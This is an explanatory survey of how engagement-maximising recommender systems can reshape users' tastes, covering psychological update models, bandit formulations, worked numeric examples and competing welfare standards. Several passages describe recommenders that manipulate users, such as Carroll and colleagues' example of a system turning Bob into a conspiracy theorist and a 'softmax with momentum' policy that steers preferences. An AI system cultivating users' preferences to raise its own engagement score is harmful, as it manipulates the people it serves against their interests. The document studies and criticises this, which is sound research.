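# Engagement-maximising recommenders and users whose tastes change through exposure, habituation and reward

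## How recommendations can change what people like

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items a person will see next from a catalogue too large to browse. Such systems order the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X and supply the suggestions on YouTube, Netflix and Amazon. People's tastes change, and what they see can be one of the causes, so a recommender may change the preferences it was designed to detect. Much of the research behind these systems nevertheless treats tastes as fixed and assumes that the system only has to find out what they are and cater to them.

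Suppose Alice dislikes sports, but her feed keeps showing her sports clips. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) use this running example in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* to consider how several well-known psychological effects would influence her.

- *Mere exposure* is the tendency to like something more after meeting it repeatedly. Alice should warm to sports as the clips grow familiar.
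- *Operant conditioning* is the strengthening or weakening of a behaviour by its consequences. If Alice expected little and a clip turns out better than that, she will watch more sport; if it underwhelms her, she will like sport even less than before.
- *Hedonic adaptation* is the return of satisfaction towards a person's baseline after a change. Alice's baseline self does not care for sports, so she should drift back to not caring, whatever the feed does.
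- *Habituation*, which Curmei and colleagues do not apply to Alice, is a weakening response to one repeated stimulus, with recovery after rest. A clip of one spectacular goal should get less of a reaction each time she sees it, and regain some of its force after a few weeks' absence.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because Alice could grow fonder of football in general while getting sick of seeing one particular goal. Curmei and colleagues also note that conditioning is a theory about behaviour, and that applying it to preferences requires a further assumption. If Alice clicks on more sports clips, that does not by itself show that she likes sports more.

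### Habituation and hedonic adaptation

Habituation and hedonic adaptation are easy to confuse because pleasure fades in both. Habituation concerns the response to a particular stimulus. *Habituation to pain*, following a 2009 revision by Rankin and colleagues, defines it as a drop in behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and not from tired senses or muscles. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* adds that the response recovers at least partly once the stimulus stops, that more frequent stimulation makes the decline steeper, and that the decline sets in faster after several rounds of repetition and rest. It applies these features to rewards as well, so that a reward that kept an animal pressing a lever loses some of its effectiveness within a session and regains it by the next.

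Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, define hedonic adaptation as a reduction in the emotional intensity of favourable and unfavourable circumstances. They review imprisonment and bereavement as well as increases in wealth, and under their definition a prisoner who becomes less miserable has adapted.

A break in exposure distinguishes habituation from hedonic adaptation. Suppose the feed stops showing Alice the spectacular goal for a month and then shows it again. If she had habituated to it, she enjoys it more than she did the last time. If her feelings had returned to her baseline, the month off does not restore her enjoyment. The feed's designer can therefore counter habituation by spacing out repeats, but not hedonic adaptation as Curmei and colleagues model it, because in their model the drift to baseline does not depend on the recommendations.

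Studies do not always separate habituation from hedonic adaptation. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) uses the broader label "hedonic decline" for any loss of enjoyment through repeated exposure. Some of the experiments that Curmei and colleagues classify as hedonic adaptation track responses to a song or a painting over about a minute, which looks at least as much like habituation.

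### What a recommender measures

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on feeds and authenticity, describes how a large platform chooses what Alice sees next. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts what may be millions of remaining items to about 500 that might interest her. A ranking model scores each of those, and a last pass reorders the list, for instance so that one creator does not fill the screen.

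Recommenders use predicted engagement to score items. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, ratings, watch time and return visits. In the simplified formula that Brown reproduces, an item's score is the predicted probability of a like, plus 3 times that of a comment, plus 10 times that of a share, plus 4 times the expected time spent looking at it, with deductions for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news.

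Platforms rank content by different measures of engagement. YouTube uses expected watch time, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Until 2012 it used click-through rate, which led to a lot of clickbait. Facebook weighs likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The code that X released in January 2026 predicts fifteen actions for each post, including replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X left out the weights, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* notes, so outsiders can't see how much each action counts.

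Companies say they care about satisfied users, and they certainly care about revenue, but they use engagement as a proxy because it is available immediately. According to the Knight essay, nobody has a good way to connect one decision about one post to its effect on Alice a year later, and the engineers know that her immediate reaction is only a substitute. Over longer periods, companies also tune their feeds for session length and return visits per day, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, because those figures represent attention they can sell to advertisers. None of these scores measures whether Alice's taste has changed since last month, or whether she is glad of the change.

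### Policies and the bandit problem

A *policy* is a rule for choosing which item a recommender shows next, given what has happened so far. Examples are "show whatever this user has clicked most" and "show sport every tenth time until she starts watching it to the end". Models usually represent a user's current preferences as a *taste vector*, a list of numbers with perhaps a low one for sport and a high one for cookery. The recommender never observes this vector, so it estimates it and corrects the estimate as the user responds.

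The standard mathematical model for choosing under this sort of ignorance is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown average payoff, and must repeatedly decide which arm to pull. Each pull gives a payoff and some information about that arm, so the gambler has to trade off trying unfamiliar arms against pulling the one that looks best. For a recommender, the arms are items and the payoff is engagement. In the classic version, the average payoffs don't change, so the only difficulty is learning them. A gambler who knew every average would always pull the best arm.

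That stops being true once an arm's payoff depends on earlier pulls. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, study the case that matches habituation. Each item has a base payoff and a satiation level, which rises whenever the user gets the item and decays while she does not. The payoff at any moment is

payoff = base − λ × satiation,

where λ measures how much satiation hurts. At each step, a fraction γ of the old satiation, plus γ for a showing in the previous round, carries over.

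In a small example, a recommender chooses between two songs over three rounds, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 4. Song A has a base payoff of 7, and song B has a base payoff of 4. A *greedy* policy, which picks the song with the highest immediate payoff, plays A in the first two rounds and gets 7 and 5. By the third round, A's payoff has fallen to 4, the same as B's, so the total is 16. Playing A, then B, then A gives 7, 4 and 6, for a total of 17. Playing B in the second round yields one point less than repeating A, but it lets A recover, which adds two points in the third round.

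Even a policy that knows all the payoffs therefore has to plan ahead. Liu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy, which always picks the item with the highest immediate payoff, is optimal when all items have the same base payoff and satiate and recover in exactly the same way. It then cycles through the catalogue. When items differ, a greedy policy can do worse than one that plans ahead, but the number of situations to consider when finding the best sequence grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

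Past recommendations can affect users in ways other than habituation. *Influential Bandits* (2025) is based on the observation that showing a user one film can lower or raise her interest in related films, so recommending one item changes the reward from recommending others. Mere exposure would increase these rewards, because each sports clip would make the next one slightly more likely to appeal to the user.

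### Serving and cultivating

A recommendation policy can *serve* a taste, by showing the user what she already likes, or *cultivate* one, by showing her items so that she comes to like them. If Alice already likes cookery videos, a feed that shows her more of them serves her taste. The feed cultivates a taste for football if it keeps showing her football through weeks of skipping because users who get through those weeks tend to become heavy viewers. This can happen without any engineer intending it, as long as the software searches for the policy that brings in the most engagement over a long enough period and cultivating tastes happens to work.

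How long is long enough depends on how far ahead the policy's objective extends. A *myopic* policy maximises only the next response. A *far-sighted* policy also takes later responses into account, usually with a *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much each period counts relative to the one before. With a discount factor of 0.5, a click two periods away counts a quarter as much as a click now; with 0.9, it counts about four fifths as much.

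*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which future points are not discounted. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this makes him like them, and the system gains 100 points each time it shows him another. Showing them produces a net loss over one round and breaks even over two. Over three or more rounds, the policy that maximises the points from Bob's responses turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

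Myopic policies can still do harm. Clickbait attracts immediate clicks but erodes the user's trust in the recommendations, an effect that only a policy with a longer horizon would take into account. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for experimenting with longer horizons. A myopic policy may also change tastes by accident. If the mere-exposure effect holds, recommending cookery to Alice, who already likes it, will make her like it more.

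### Better off by which yardstick?

None of this shows whether Alice is worse off for having become a football fan. *User welfare* means how well off the user is, which is vague without a stated standard for judging it.

One option is to judge every clip by the preferences Alice had before she used the feed, which seems to remove any reward for changing them. The drawback is lock-in, where a person who would have changed her mind for good reasons gets more of what she used to want. This standard also doesn't reliably prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was miserable.

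One could also judge each clip by Alice's taste when she watches it. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over time comes close to this, because her clicks each day reflect her taste that day. The objection, as Bob's case shows, is that a recommender can then score higher by changing users' tastes so that they are easier to please.

A third yardstick is the *endorsed choice*, one the person approves of on reflection rather than makes on impulse. Brown takes the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. Alice may scroll through match highlights at one in the morning and wish she didn't want to. Clicks are poor evidence of what people endorse, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based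 algorithm picked for them. But what people endorse on reflection can also change. Brown grants that people partly construct their considered desires, sometimes only because a friend asked the right question, and a feed could presumably prompt them too.

The last is felt enjoyment, or how pleasant the time is as she spends it. Using this measure avoids having to decide which version of Alice has authority, but it fully counts pleasures she is ashamed of and leaves out things she finds worthwhile but too difficult to enjoy.

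Measures of how well a recommender serves someone can disagree sharply when that person's tastes change. Suppose a man cares for neither opera nor gambling. One feed plays him arias until he buys a season ticket, while another shows him betting clips until he bets every weekend. Both feeds served him badly by his original tastes and well by his new ones, so neither measure distinguishes the two cases, though most people would want to. Asking whether he endorses the change does distinguish them if he is glad to have become an opera-goer and wishes he had never placed a bet. Measuring his enjoyment could favour either feed, since he may be bored during the third act and his Saturday bet may be the best part of his week.

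Carroll and colleagues make the same point formally by showing that the influence in Bob's case can look desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. If that is right, mathematics alone cannot settle which standard to use for judging influence. They propose a cautious test, under which a policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every taste the user could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from the path they would have taken under a baseline policy. This is more permissive, but somebody has to choose the baseline, and nobody can observe how Alice's preferences would have developed without the feed.

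### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from their assumptions. For instance, a model can show that a policy with a given horizon would cultivate a taste in a user who responds in a given way, but not that real users respond that way. Curmei and colleagues say their equations need testing on data before anyone uses them to model a real system, and they criticise earlier models for predicting that a user's interest in a topic grows without limit.

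Laboratory experiments can show whether exposure changes what people like, because the experimenter decides who sees what. But the conditions are artificial. Much of the work on mere exposure uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them, and sessions tend to be short, while people use a feed for years.

Usage records cover years of behaviour with real content, but what Alice watched depends on what the feed offered her, and Liu and colleagues add that people with strong opinions are more likely to leave a review. A second problem is that if Alice starts watching tennis, her taste may have changed, or she may have liked tennis all along and the system's estimate of her taste was wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) calls this gap between the system's estimate and a user's true preferences "embedding bias".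 Field experiments, which assign different feeds at random, deal with the first problem but only sometimes with the second. They also tend to stop before the system has finished relearning from the behaviour that the experiment produced.

Surveys and clinical questionnaires can measure whether people approve of their own use and how they feel, which clicks don't show. But they depend on people reporting this accurately, and a correlation between heavy use and low mood doesn't show which came first.

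Court records can include internal documents that show what a company measured, knew and wanted, which outside researchers rarely see. But a verdict establishes only whether a design broke a particular law, and a settlement may leave that undecided.

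## Equations for exposure, conditioning and adaptation

Curmei and colleagues write mere exposure, operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation as equations for how Alice's taste vector changes after each recommendation. In their model, each item also has a vector, which describes its content and never changes. Alice's rating of an item is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors, adding up the results to get the *dot product*, and then adding some random noise.

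Suppose there are only two topics, sport and cookery, and Alice's taste vector is (−0.4, 0.8). A sports clip has the vector (1, 0), so she rates it (−0.4 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = −0.4, ignoring the noise. A cookery clip has the vector (0, 1), and she rates it 0.8.

### The three update rules

All three rules move Alice's taste part of the way towards a target. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the effect, and the examples here use γ = 0.1.

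Under mere exposure, the target is the item she has just seen:

new taste = taste + γ × (item − taste)

The sports clip minus Alice's taste is (1.4, −0.8). Adding a tenth of that difference to her taste gives (−0.26, 0.72), so she now rates the clip −0.26 instead of −0.4. After four sports clips in a row she gives sport a positive rating, and after eight she prefers it to cookery. Whether a recommender would gain engagement overall by showing her those eight clips depends partly on its horizon.

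The rule has two odd consequences. First, Alice's taste for cookery falls from 0.8 to 0.72, although nothing has put her off it. Second, exposure can reduce liking. A cookery fanatic with a taste of (0, 2) rates the cookery clip 2, but watching it moves her taste towards (0, 1), so she rates it 1.9 the next time.

Operant conditioning depends on surprise:

new taste = taste + γ × |surprise| × (target − taste)

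The target is the item's vector if the surprise is pleasant and the negative of that vector if it is unpleasant. Curmei and colleagues calculate the surprise from the difference between Alice's rating and the rating she expected, which is an average of her past ratings that gives recent ones more weight. They take the arctangent of this difference to limit the effect of large surprises.

If Alice has been watching cookery and has come to expect 0.8, the sports clip falls short by 1.2, which the arctangent turns into a surprise of −0.88. Her taste moves 8.8% of the way towards (−1, 0), to about (−0.45, 0.73), so she likes sport even less. If a run of bad clips had instead lowered her expectation to −1, the same sports clip would be a pleasant surprise, and her taste for sport would rise to about −0.32.

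The formula printed in the paper subtracts the rating from the expectation, which reverses the sign. It would raise Alice's liking for sport to about −0.28 because the clip disappointed her. The paper's explanation of the rule and its account of the simulations both require the opposite order, so this is probably a misprint. The paper also misstates the range of the arctangent, which is about −1.57 to 1.57, not −1 to 1.

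A more basic problem is that the expectation pools everything Alice has watched, so after an evening of excellent cookery videos, a sports clip she quite enjoyed would count as a disappointment and make her like sport less.

Under hedonic adaptation, the target is a fixed baseline taste:

new taste = taste + γ × (baseline − taste)

Suppose mere exposure has moved Alice from her baseline of (−0.4, 0.8) to (−0.26, 0.72). One round of adaptation undoes a tenth of the change and leaves her at about (−0.27, 0.73).

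Because the shown item doesn't appear in the equation, the rule can't represent boredom with one item. In the song experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, listeners' enjoyment fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into a song. In the model, a listener who starts at her baseline stays there however long the song plays. To produce the fall, the model would need a variable that records what she has heard, like the satiation level in Liu and colleagues' bandit.

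### Do tastes stay within bounds?

Curmei and colleagues prove that no sequence of recommendations can make the taste vector grow without limit, even if all three effects operate at once, as long as their strengths add up to no more than 1. This is because each update takes a weighted average of the old taste and a target. With mere exposure at γ = 0.1, for example, Alice's new taste is 90% old taste and 10% sports clip, so it lies on the straight line between them.

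Take the smallest region without dents or holes that contains her starting taste, every item vector and the negative of every item vector. Any average of two points in this region is also in it. Her taste starts inside the region, so by induction it never leaves.

The proof as written has two gaps. First, it leaves the adaptation baseline out of the region, so a user whose baseline lies outside the region would drift out of it. Adding the baseline to the region fixes this. Second, the proof relies on surprises of at most 1. With a surprise of 1.57 and a γ above about 0.64, the conditioning rule would overshoot its target, and the result would no longer be an average.

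The conclusion still holds, because an overshoot leaves the user at no more than 57% of her previous distance from the target, so overshoots can't build up. At γ = 0.1 there are no overshoots. But the proposition omits the random noise that the simulations add to each update, and with that noise there is no strict bound.

### What the simulated users did

The simulations use up to 5,000 items and vectors of two or eight numbers. The recommender starts with a random estimate of the user's taste.

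Curmei and colleagues compare four kinds of recommender. A uniform recommender picks items at random, a constant one always shows the same item, and a greedy one shows the item with the highest predicted rating. A *softmax* recommender chooses each item with a probability that rises exponentially with its predicted rating, and a parameter β sets how steeply. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at a very high β it is almost greedy.

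When mere exposure is the only effect, the constant and greedy recommenders draw the user's taste to the item they keep showing, and it stays there. The greedy recommender does this without planning ahead, because each showing moves her taste closer to the item, which makes the item a better choice for the next showing. The uniform recommender pulls her taste in all directions, so it ends up near zero and she has no strong liking for anything. Under the softmax recommender, her taste keeps wandering, quickly but near zero when β is 1, and more slowly but further from zero when β is 3.

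Conditioning produces oscillations. Under the greedy recommender, the first item exceeds the user's expectation of zero, so her taste moves towards it and the recommender shows it again. Her ratings keep rising until her expectation catches up with them. Random noise then causes a slight disappointment, and her taste moves towards the item's negative. Because her taste is now close to the item and far from its negative, moving even a small fraction of that distance is a large drop, which makes her next rating more disappointing still. This repeats until she has almost no preferences left, and she stays that way until her expectation has fallen far enough for another item to exceed it.

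The swings are larger and more frequent when β is higher. They are also more frequent when the user's expectation depends mostly on her latest ratings.

Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such oscillations in the psychological literature. They consider two explanations: psychologists may not have studied the kind of repeated stimulus a softmax recommender provides, or the equation may be wrong. The second seems more likely, because the crash comes from using the item's negative as the target, and no experiment they cite supports that choice. They suggest weakening the response to unpleasant surprises and giving early ratings less weight.

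Adaptation alone returns the user to her baseline under every recommender. Combined with the other effects, it keeps her closer to the baseline but does not cancel them. For example, Alice might watch only sports clips, with an exposure strength of 0.1 and an adaptation strength of 0.01. Her taste then settles at about (0.87, 0.07), where the two effects balance, ten elevenths of the way from her baseline to the clip. She is a sports fan with hardly any interest in cookery for as long as the clips continue.

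When Curmei and colleagues gave the recommender perfect knowledge of the user's taste, they saw similar patterns. The changes in taste therefore come mainly from the update rules rather than from errors in the recommender's estimates.

### Softmax with momentum

Curmei and colleagues measure engagement as the average rating over time, and diversity as the *entropy* of the items consumed, which is high when consumption is spread evenly over the catalogue. If tastes never change, softmax gives the best possible trade-off between the two, because some softmax rule has the highest entropy among all ways of choosing items that reach a given average rating.

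The "softmax with momentum" recommender is a variant that exploits mere exposure. It rules out every item whose vector points against the latest change in its estimate of the user's taste, then picks from the remaining items by softmax. If Alice has been drifting from cookery towards sport, it shows her items that carry her further towards sport.

In a two-dimensional simulation with mere exposure, this method makes the user's taste circle through the space of items faster than ordinary softmax does. It beats ordinary softmax on both engagement and diversity. When the user's taste is fixed, it does worse, as the theorem implies.

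Suppose Alice's feed gets her into football in spring, true crime in summer and gardening in autumn. Her ratings are high throughout because each reflects her taste at the time, which the feed has shaped. Her consumption for the year is diverse because the count pools the three seasons, but at any moment the policy excludes about half the catalogue. The entropy is the same for a person with broad interests as for one whom the feed has moved from one narrow interest to the next.

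High engagement and high diversity therefore don't show that a recommender has served anyone's existing tastes. Curmei and colleagues consider it arguably undesirable to change a user's preferences deliberately to raise a diversity score. They add that a real system with the same effect could be much harder to recognise than this one, where the push on preferences is visible in the formula. However, the simulation doesn't show how easily the method would work on a real catalogue, and its two-dimensional tastes have few ways to move other than in a circle.

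### Earlier models with runaway tastes

Curmei and colleagues wrote partly in response to models that predicted ever more extreme preferences. In one such model, from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), the user has a separate level of interest in each item. Her interest goes up by a fixed step when she clicks on the item and down by the same step when she sees it and doesn't click. She is more likely to click when her interest is higher, so a rise in interest makes further rises more likely.

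Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item goes to plus or minus infinity if the item keeps appearing, the size of each change is limited, and interest tends to rise once it is high and fall once it is low. In their simulations, a recommender shows five items at a time from a pool of 100. Unless it picks at random, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrow to the five items whose clicks raise interest fastest. Random recommendations also push interests to extremes, but more slowly. The best remedies are to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that no item has to reappear indefinitely.

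The result depends heavily on the assumption that clicking increases interest. Jiang and colleagues draw the steps at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so clicking lowers interest for about half the items. They state that interest in every item still goes to infinity, but their theorem doesn't cover these items. When interest in such an item gets high, the user clicks more, and the clicks lower her interest again, a crude form of boredom that prevents the runaway.

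Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use Alice's response to one football clip to predict her response to the next. Their model represents each user and item as a vector. The recommender predicts the probability that a user will like an item, and her true probability is further from 50% than the prediction. For a user of medium sensitivity, for example, a prediction of 62% corresponds to a true probability of about 79%, and a prediction of 38% to about 21%.

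The recommender has underestimated her enthusiasm, so it adjusts its estimate, which makes her true taste more extreme again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the estimated taste vector gets longer with every update, provided that the items are varied enough and the estimate doesn't start at exactly zero. In their simulations, which started from real film and song ratings, the probability of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1. This drift came from the assumed equation, since the ratings supplied only the starting point.

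Curmei and colleagues make a different objection to each model. They say that Jiang and colleagues' model implausibly predicts unlimited interest in one type of content. This is a little unfair if they are objecting to the unbounded scale, because the interest level only determines the probability of a click, which can't go above 1. Jiang and colleagues also show how to restate their results for a bounded interest scale. But the restated prediction, that the user comes to click on some items every time and on others never, isn't very plausible either.

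Their objection to Kalimeris and colleagues' model is about causation and is more damaging. In that model, the user's true taste depends directly on the recommender's estimate of it. If the system wrongly guesses that Alice likes sport, she likes sport before it has shown her any clips. A recommender can influence Alice only through what it shows her, so a model of influence should make her taste depend on what she sees.

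Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week were "borderline" problematic, mainly because of near-nudity. They cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth of their usual value for the treatment group. The experiment ran for three weeks with 37,000 users in each group. The treatment group saw progressively less borderline content than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

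This is evidence that showing these users less borderline content didn't reduce engagement on Facebook. Nobody measured the users' tastes, so it doesn't show that those tastes had drifted in the first place. The gap between the groups may have widened because users lost interest, or because the recommender was learning from a different record of clicks.

### Attempts to estimate such models

Curmei and colleagues recommend a four-step method: state a psychological effect, put it into equations, derive predictions, and test them against data from a real recommender. They did not carry out the fourth step, so their simulations can't show how large γ is for a real person or whether it differs from zero.

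Two years later, the field was in much the same position. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, reviewed mathematical models of recommenders and their users. Most of the work they reviewed used models to anticipate or control effects on society, and they saw room for more work on monitoring actual interactions.

In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) used data from Deezer, the music service where they worked, to fit a model of exposure. They criticise Curmei and colleagues' exposure rule because it only moves a user's preferences towards the item and never lets liking decline from overexposure. They also object that a new interest needn't weaken old ones, since a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. In the sport and cookery example, that weakening is the drop from 0.8 to 0.72.

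Their model keeps the listener's vector fixed, but each play of a song reduces her distance from that song, an effect that fades over time. Her interest peaks at a moderate distance, so repeated plays can increase her interest in a difficult song and reduce it in an easy one. They trained and tested the model on about 1.5 million plays, by 3,600 users, of 878 newly released songs, to predict whether a user would listen to more than 80% of a song the next time it came up.

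The model scored 64.3% on a measure that weights listening and not listening equally, where guessing would score 50%. Predicting that the user would do the same as last time scored 59.9%. The improvement is modest, and it isn't direct evidence against the linear exposure rule, because Sguerra and colleagues didn't test that rule on the same data. They also didn't assign plays at random, so a listener may have played a song often because she already liked it.

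Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025) model the three effects for advertising in *Ads that Stick*. Each ad brings a reward that depends on how many ads the user has already seen, minus a penalty for each earlier ad. That penalty is multiplied by a factor δ for each unit of time since the earlier ad. With δ = 0.5, the penalty for an earlier ad is 0.5 after one unit of time and 0.125 after three.

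Boredom therefore depends on the number and timing of exposures, as it should. Curmei and colleagues' adaptation rule doesn't allow this. Darmasubramanian and colleagues attribute the penalty to operant conditioning, though they acknowledge that they mainly mean annoyance or satiation. They also cite Curmei and colleagues for a real-world δ of 0.98, but Curmei and colleagues never estimated δ from data. In their model, δ controls how quickly old ratings lose their influence on a user's expectation, not how quickly irritation fades.

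In principle, one can estimate the exposure rule. The user's next taste is a weighted sum of their old taste and the item, and the rating multiplies taste by item. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of such systems, includes changing preferences among its examples. It reviews results on how accurately one can learn such a system from a single sequence of inputs and outputs, which here would be one user's recommendations and ratings.

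Because of the multiplication, each rating gives information only about the tastes that the item touches. Alice's rating of a sports clip depends on her taste for sport and not on her taste for cookery. A greedy recommender that has settled on sport will therefore estimate her taste for sport very well, but it would have to show her cookery clips to find out whether she has lost interest in cookery.

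## When maximising engagement means cultivating a taste

Whether cultivating a taste maximises engagement depends on how much engagement the recommender loses at first, how much it gains later and how heavily it discounts that later gain. A hypothetical example shows how these combine.

Nadia likes cookery a lot and chess a little, so her taste vector is (0.8, 0.3). The recommender has a cookery video, A = (1, 0), and a chess stream, B = (0, 1.5). Her taste follows the mere-exposure rule with γ = 0.1, so each showing moves her taste a tenth of the way towards the item. There is no noise, and she watches whatever the recommender shows her.

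At first, A's rating is 0.8 and B's is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. If the recommender always shows A, her taste approaches (1, 0) and A's rating approaches 1. If it always shows B, her taste approaches (0, 1.5) and B's rating approaches 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

B gets higher ratings in the long run only because its vector is longer. If B were (0, 1), both ratings would end at 1 and cultivating a taste for chess would never be worthwhile. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons why some tastes may be more profitable in practice. A platform may have more content for them, or a strong preference for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild interest in many.

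### How patient the recommender has to be

After t showings of the same item, 0.9^t of the original gap remains. The next rating is therefore

always A: 1 − 0.2 × 0.9^t

always B: 2.25 − 1.8 × 0.9^t

B earns 0.35 less than A would on the first showing, 0.19 less on the second and 0.05 less on the third. On the fourth it earns 0.08 more, and it stays ahead on every later showing. Without discounting, B's total overtakes A's at the sixth showing.

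Now let β be the discount factor (not the softmax parameter that had the same letter earlier). Weighting each rating by β^t and adding up over an endless future gives B a total lead of

1.25/(1 − β) − 1.6/(1 − 0.9β).

Write Δ for the long-run gain of 1.25 and δ for the first-period loss of 0.35. Then 1.6 is Δ + δ, and 0.9 is 1 − γ. Multiplying out the two denominators and cancelling shows that the lead is positive exactly when

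βγΔ/(1 − β) > δ.

With these numbers, 0.125β must exceed 0.35(1 − β), so β must exceed about 0.74. If Nadia's taste moved by only a hundredth of the gap per showing, β would have to exceed about 0.97.

How demanding the 0.74 threshold is depends on the length of a period. If each period is one clip, almost any recommender that optimises beyond the current session passes it. If each period is a month, the recommender has to weight next month's engagement at least three quarters as heavily as this month's. The chance that Nadia leaves works like extra discounting. With a β of 0.8 and a 10% chance of losing her after each showing, the effective discount factor is 0.72, which is below 0.74, so always showing A is better.

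This calculation compares only two constant policies, so it doesn't prove that either is optimal. At a β of 0.74, showing A once and then B for ever does worse than both, but there are infinitely many other sequences, and a real catalogue has more than two items.

Hedonic adaptation makes cultivation less profitable. Suppose that each update also pulls Nadia back towards her starting taste at a rate α:

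new taste = taste + γ × (item − taste) + α × (starting taste − taste)

If α is also 0.1, she settles halfway between her starting taste and the item. A's rating then ends at 0.9 and B's at 1.35. The condition becomes

β(γΔ − αδ)/(1 − β) > δ,

and the threshold rises to about 0.80. Once α is more than Δ/δ, or about 3.6, times as large as γ, the bracket is negative and cultivation never pays, however patient the recommender is. Nadia would slip back towards cookery so fast that B's rating would never catch up with A's.

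### Which policy is better for Nadia?

Judged by her starting taste, each showing of A is worth 0.8 and each showing of B is worth 0.45, so always showing A is better at any discount factor. Judged by her taste at the time of each showing, always showing B is better if β is above the threshold. A far-sighted recommender that maximises engagement therefore always shows B, even though this is worse by her starting taste.

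A myopic recommender can also serve a user badly. Suppose Nadia has a discount factor of 0.9 and the recommender has one of 0.5. The recommender always shows A, which is worth about 8.9 to Nadia by her current taste and her own discount factor. Always showing B would have been worth about 13.0. A parent who keeps serving vegetables to a reluctant child likewise accepts a worse result now for a better one later.

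The example also treats a high rating as a sign that Nadia is well off. If she watches chess on impulse and regrets it, her current ratings are also the wrong measure of her wellbeing.

### Planned and accidental cultivation

Always showing B is planned cultivation, because the recommender gives up engagement now to make the user more responsive later. A myopic recommender never does this, but it can still change what Nadia likes.

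The recommender begins with A. The first showing raises A's rating to 0.82 and lowers B's to about 0.41, so it shows A again, and after ten showings her interest in chess has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.1. If it instead starts with a bad estimate of her taste and shows her chess twice by mistake, A's rating becomes 0.65 and B's 0.79. Even if the recommender then learns her taste perfectly, it will keep showing her chess for good, so the two early errors determine which taste she ends up with. The greedy recommender in Curmei and colleagues' simulations locked users in this way.

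Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study biased assimilation, in which people's tastes move towards content they already agree with and away from content they don't. They describe an earlier proof that a population of such people almost surely polarises in the long run, even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items.

Shortening the horizon can therefore remove planned cultivation but not accidental cultivation. Planned cultivation is also hard to spot from outside, because a recommender that shows Nadia an item with a low predicted rating may be cultivating a taste or testing whether its prediction is wrong.

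If the test succeeds, engagement can stay high without any change in taste. In the model in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a temporary push for one category produces data about users who liked it all along. If the signal is strong enough to change the system's policy, the feed keeps showing them more of that category after the push ends. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) examines a monopolist platform's choice between familiar and unfamiliar goods. The most profitable policy steers consumers to what is already popular under pessimistic beliefs about what they will turn out to buy, and to things they have rarely tried under optimistic beliefs.

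In principle, ratings can be used to distinguish discovery from cultivation. Nadia's ratings should climb through 0.45, 0.63 and 0.79 if she is acquiring a taste for chess, but should be high from the first one if she already liked it. Real responses are noisier, and many are clicks rather than ratings.

### Why longer horizons create an incentive

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, the source of the story about Bob and the conspiracy theories, gives a general version of the threshold. It models a user whose reward function can change in response to the system's actions. A policy *influences* the user if her reward function evolves differently under it than it would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences her. By this definition of influence, the "always A" policy also influences Nadia, because it moves her towards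 pure cookery.

Their theorem covers a user with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If some policy earns a higher average reward per period after the switch than any policy could earn without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the sum of the user's responses causes the switch. A permanent gain, however small, eventually outweighs a one-off loss. The theorem would not apply to Nadia under strong hedonic adaptation, because her new taste would no longer yield a higher average reward.

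The horizon also limits what a system can learn to do. If it takes ten steps to give a user a taste for chess, a system that trains on five-step episodes can't learn that doing so increases engagement. But Carroll and colleagues show that no choice of horizon removes every bad incentive, because clickbait increases engagement even at a horizon of one.

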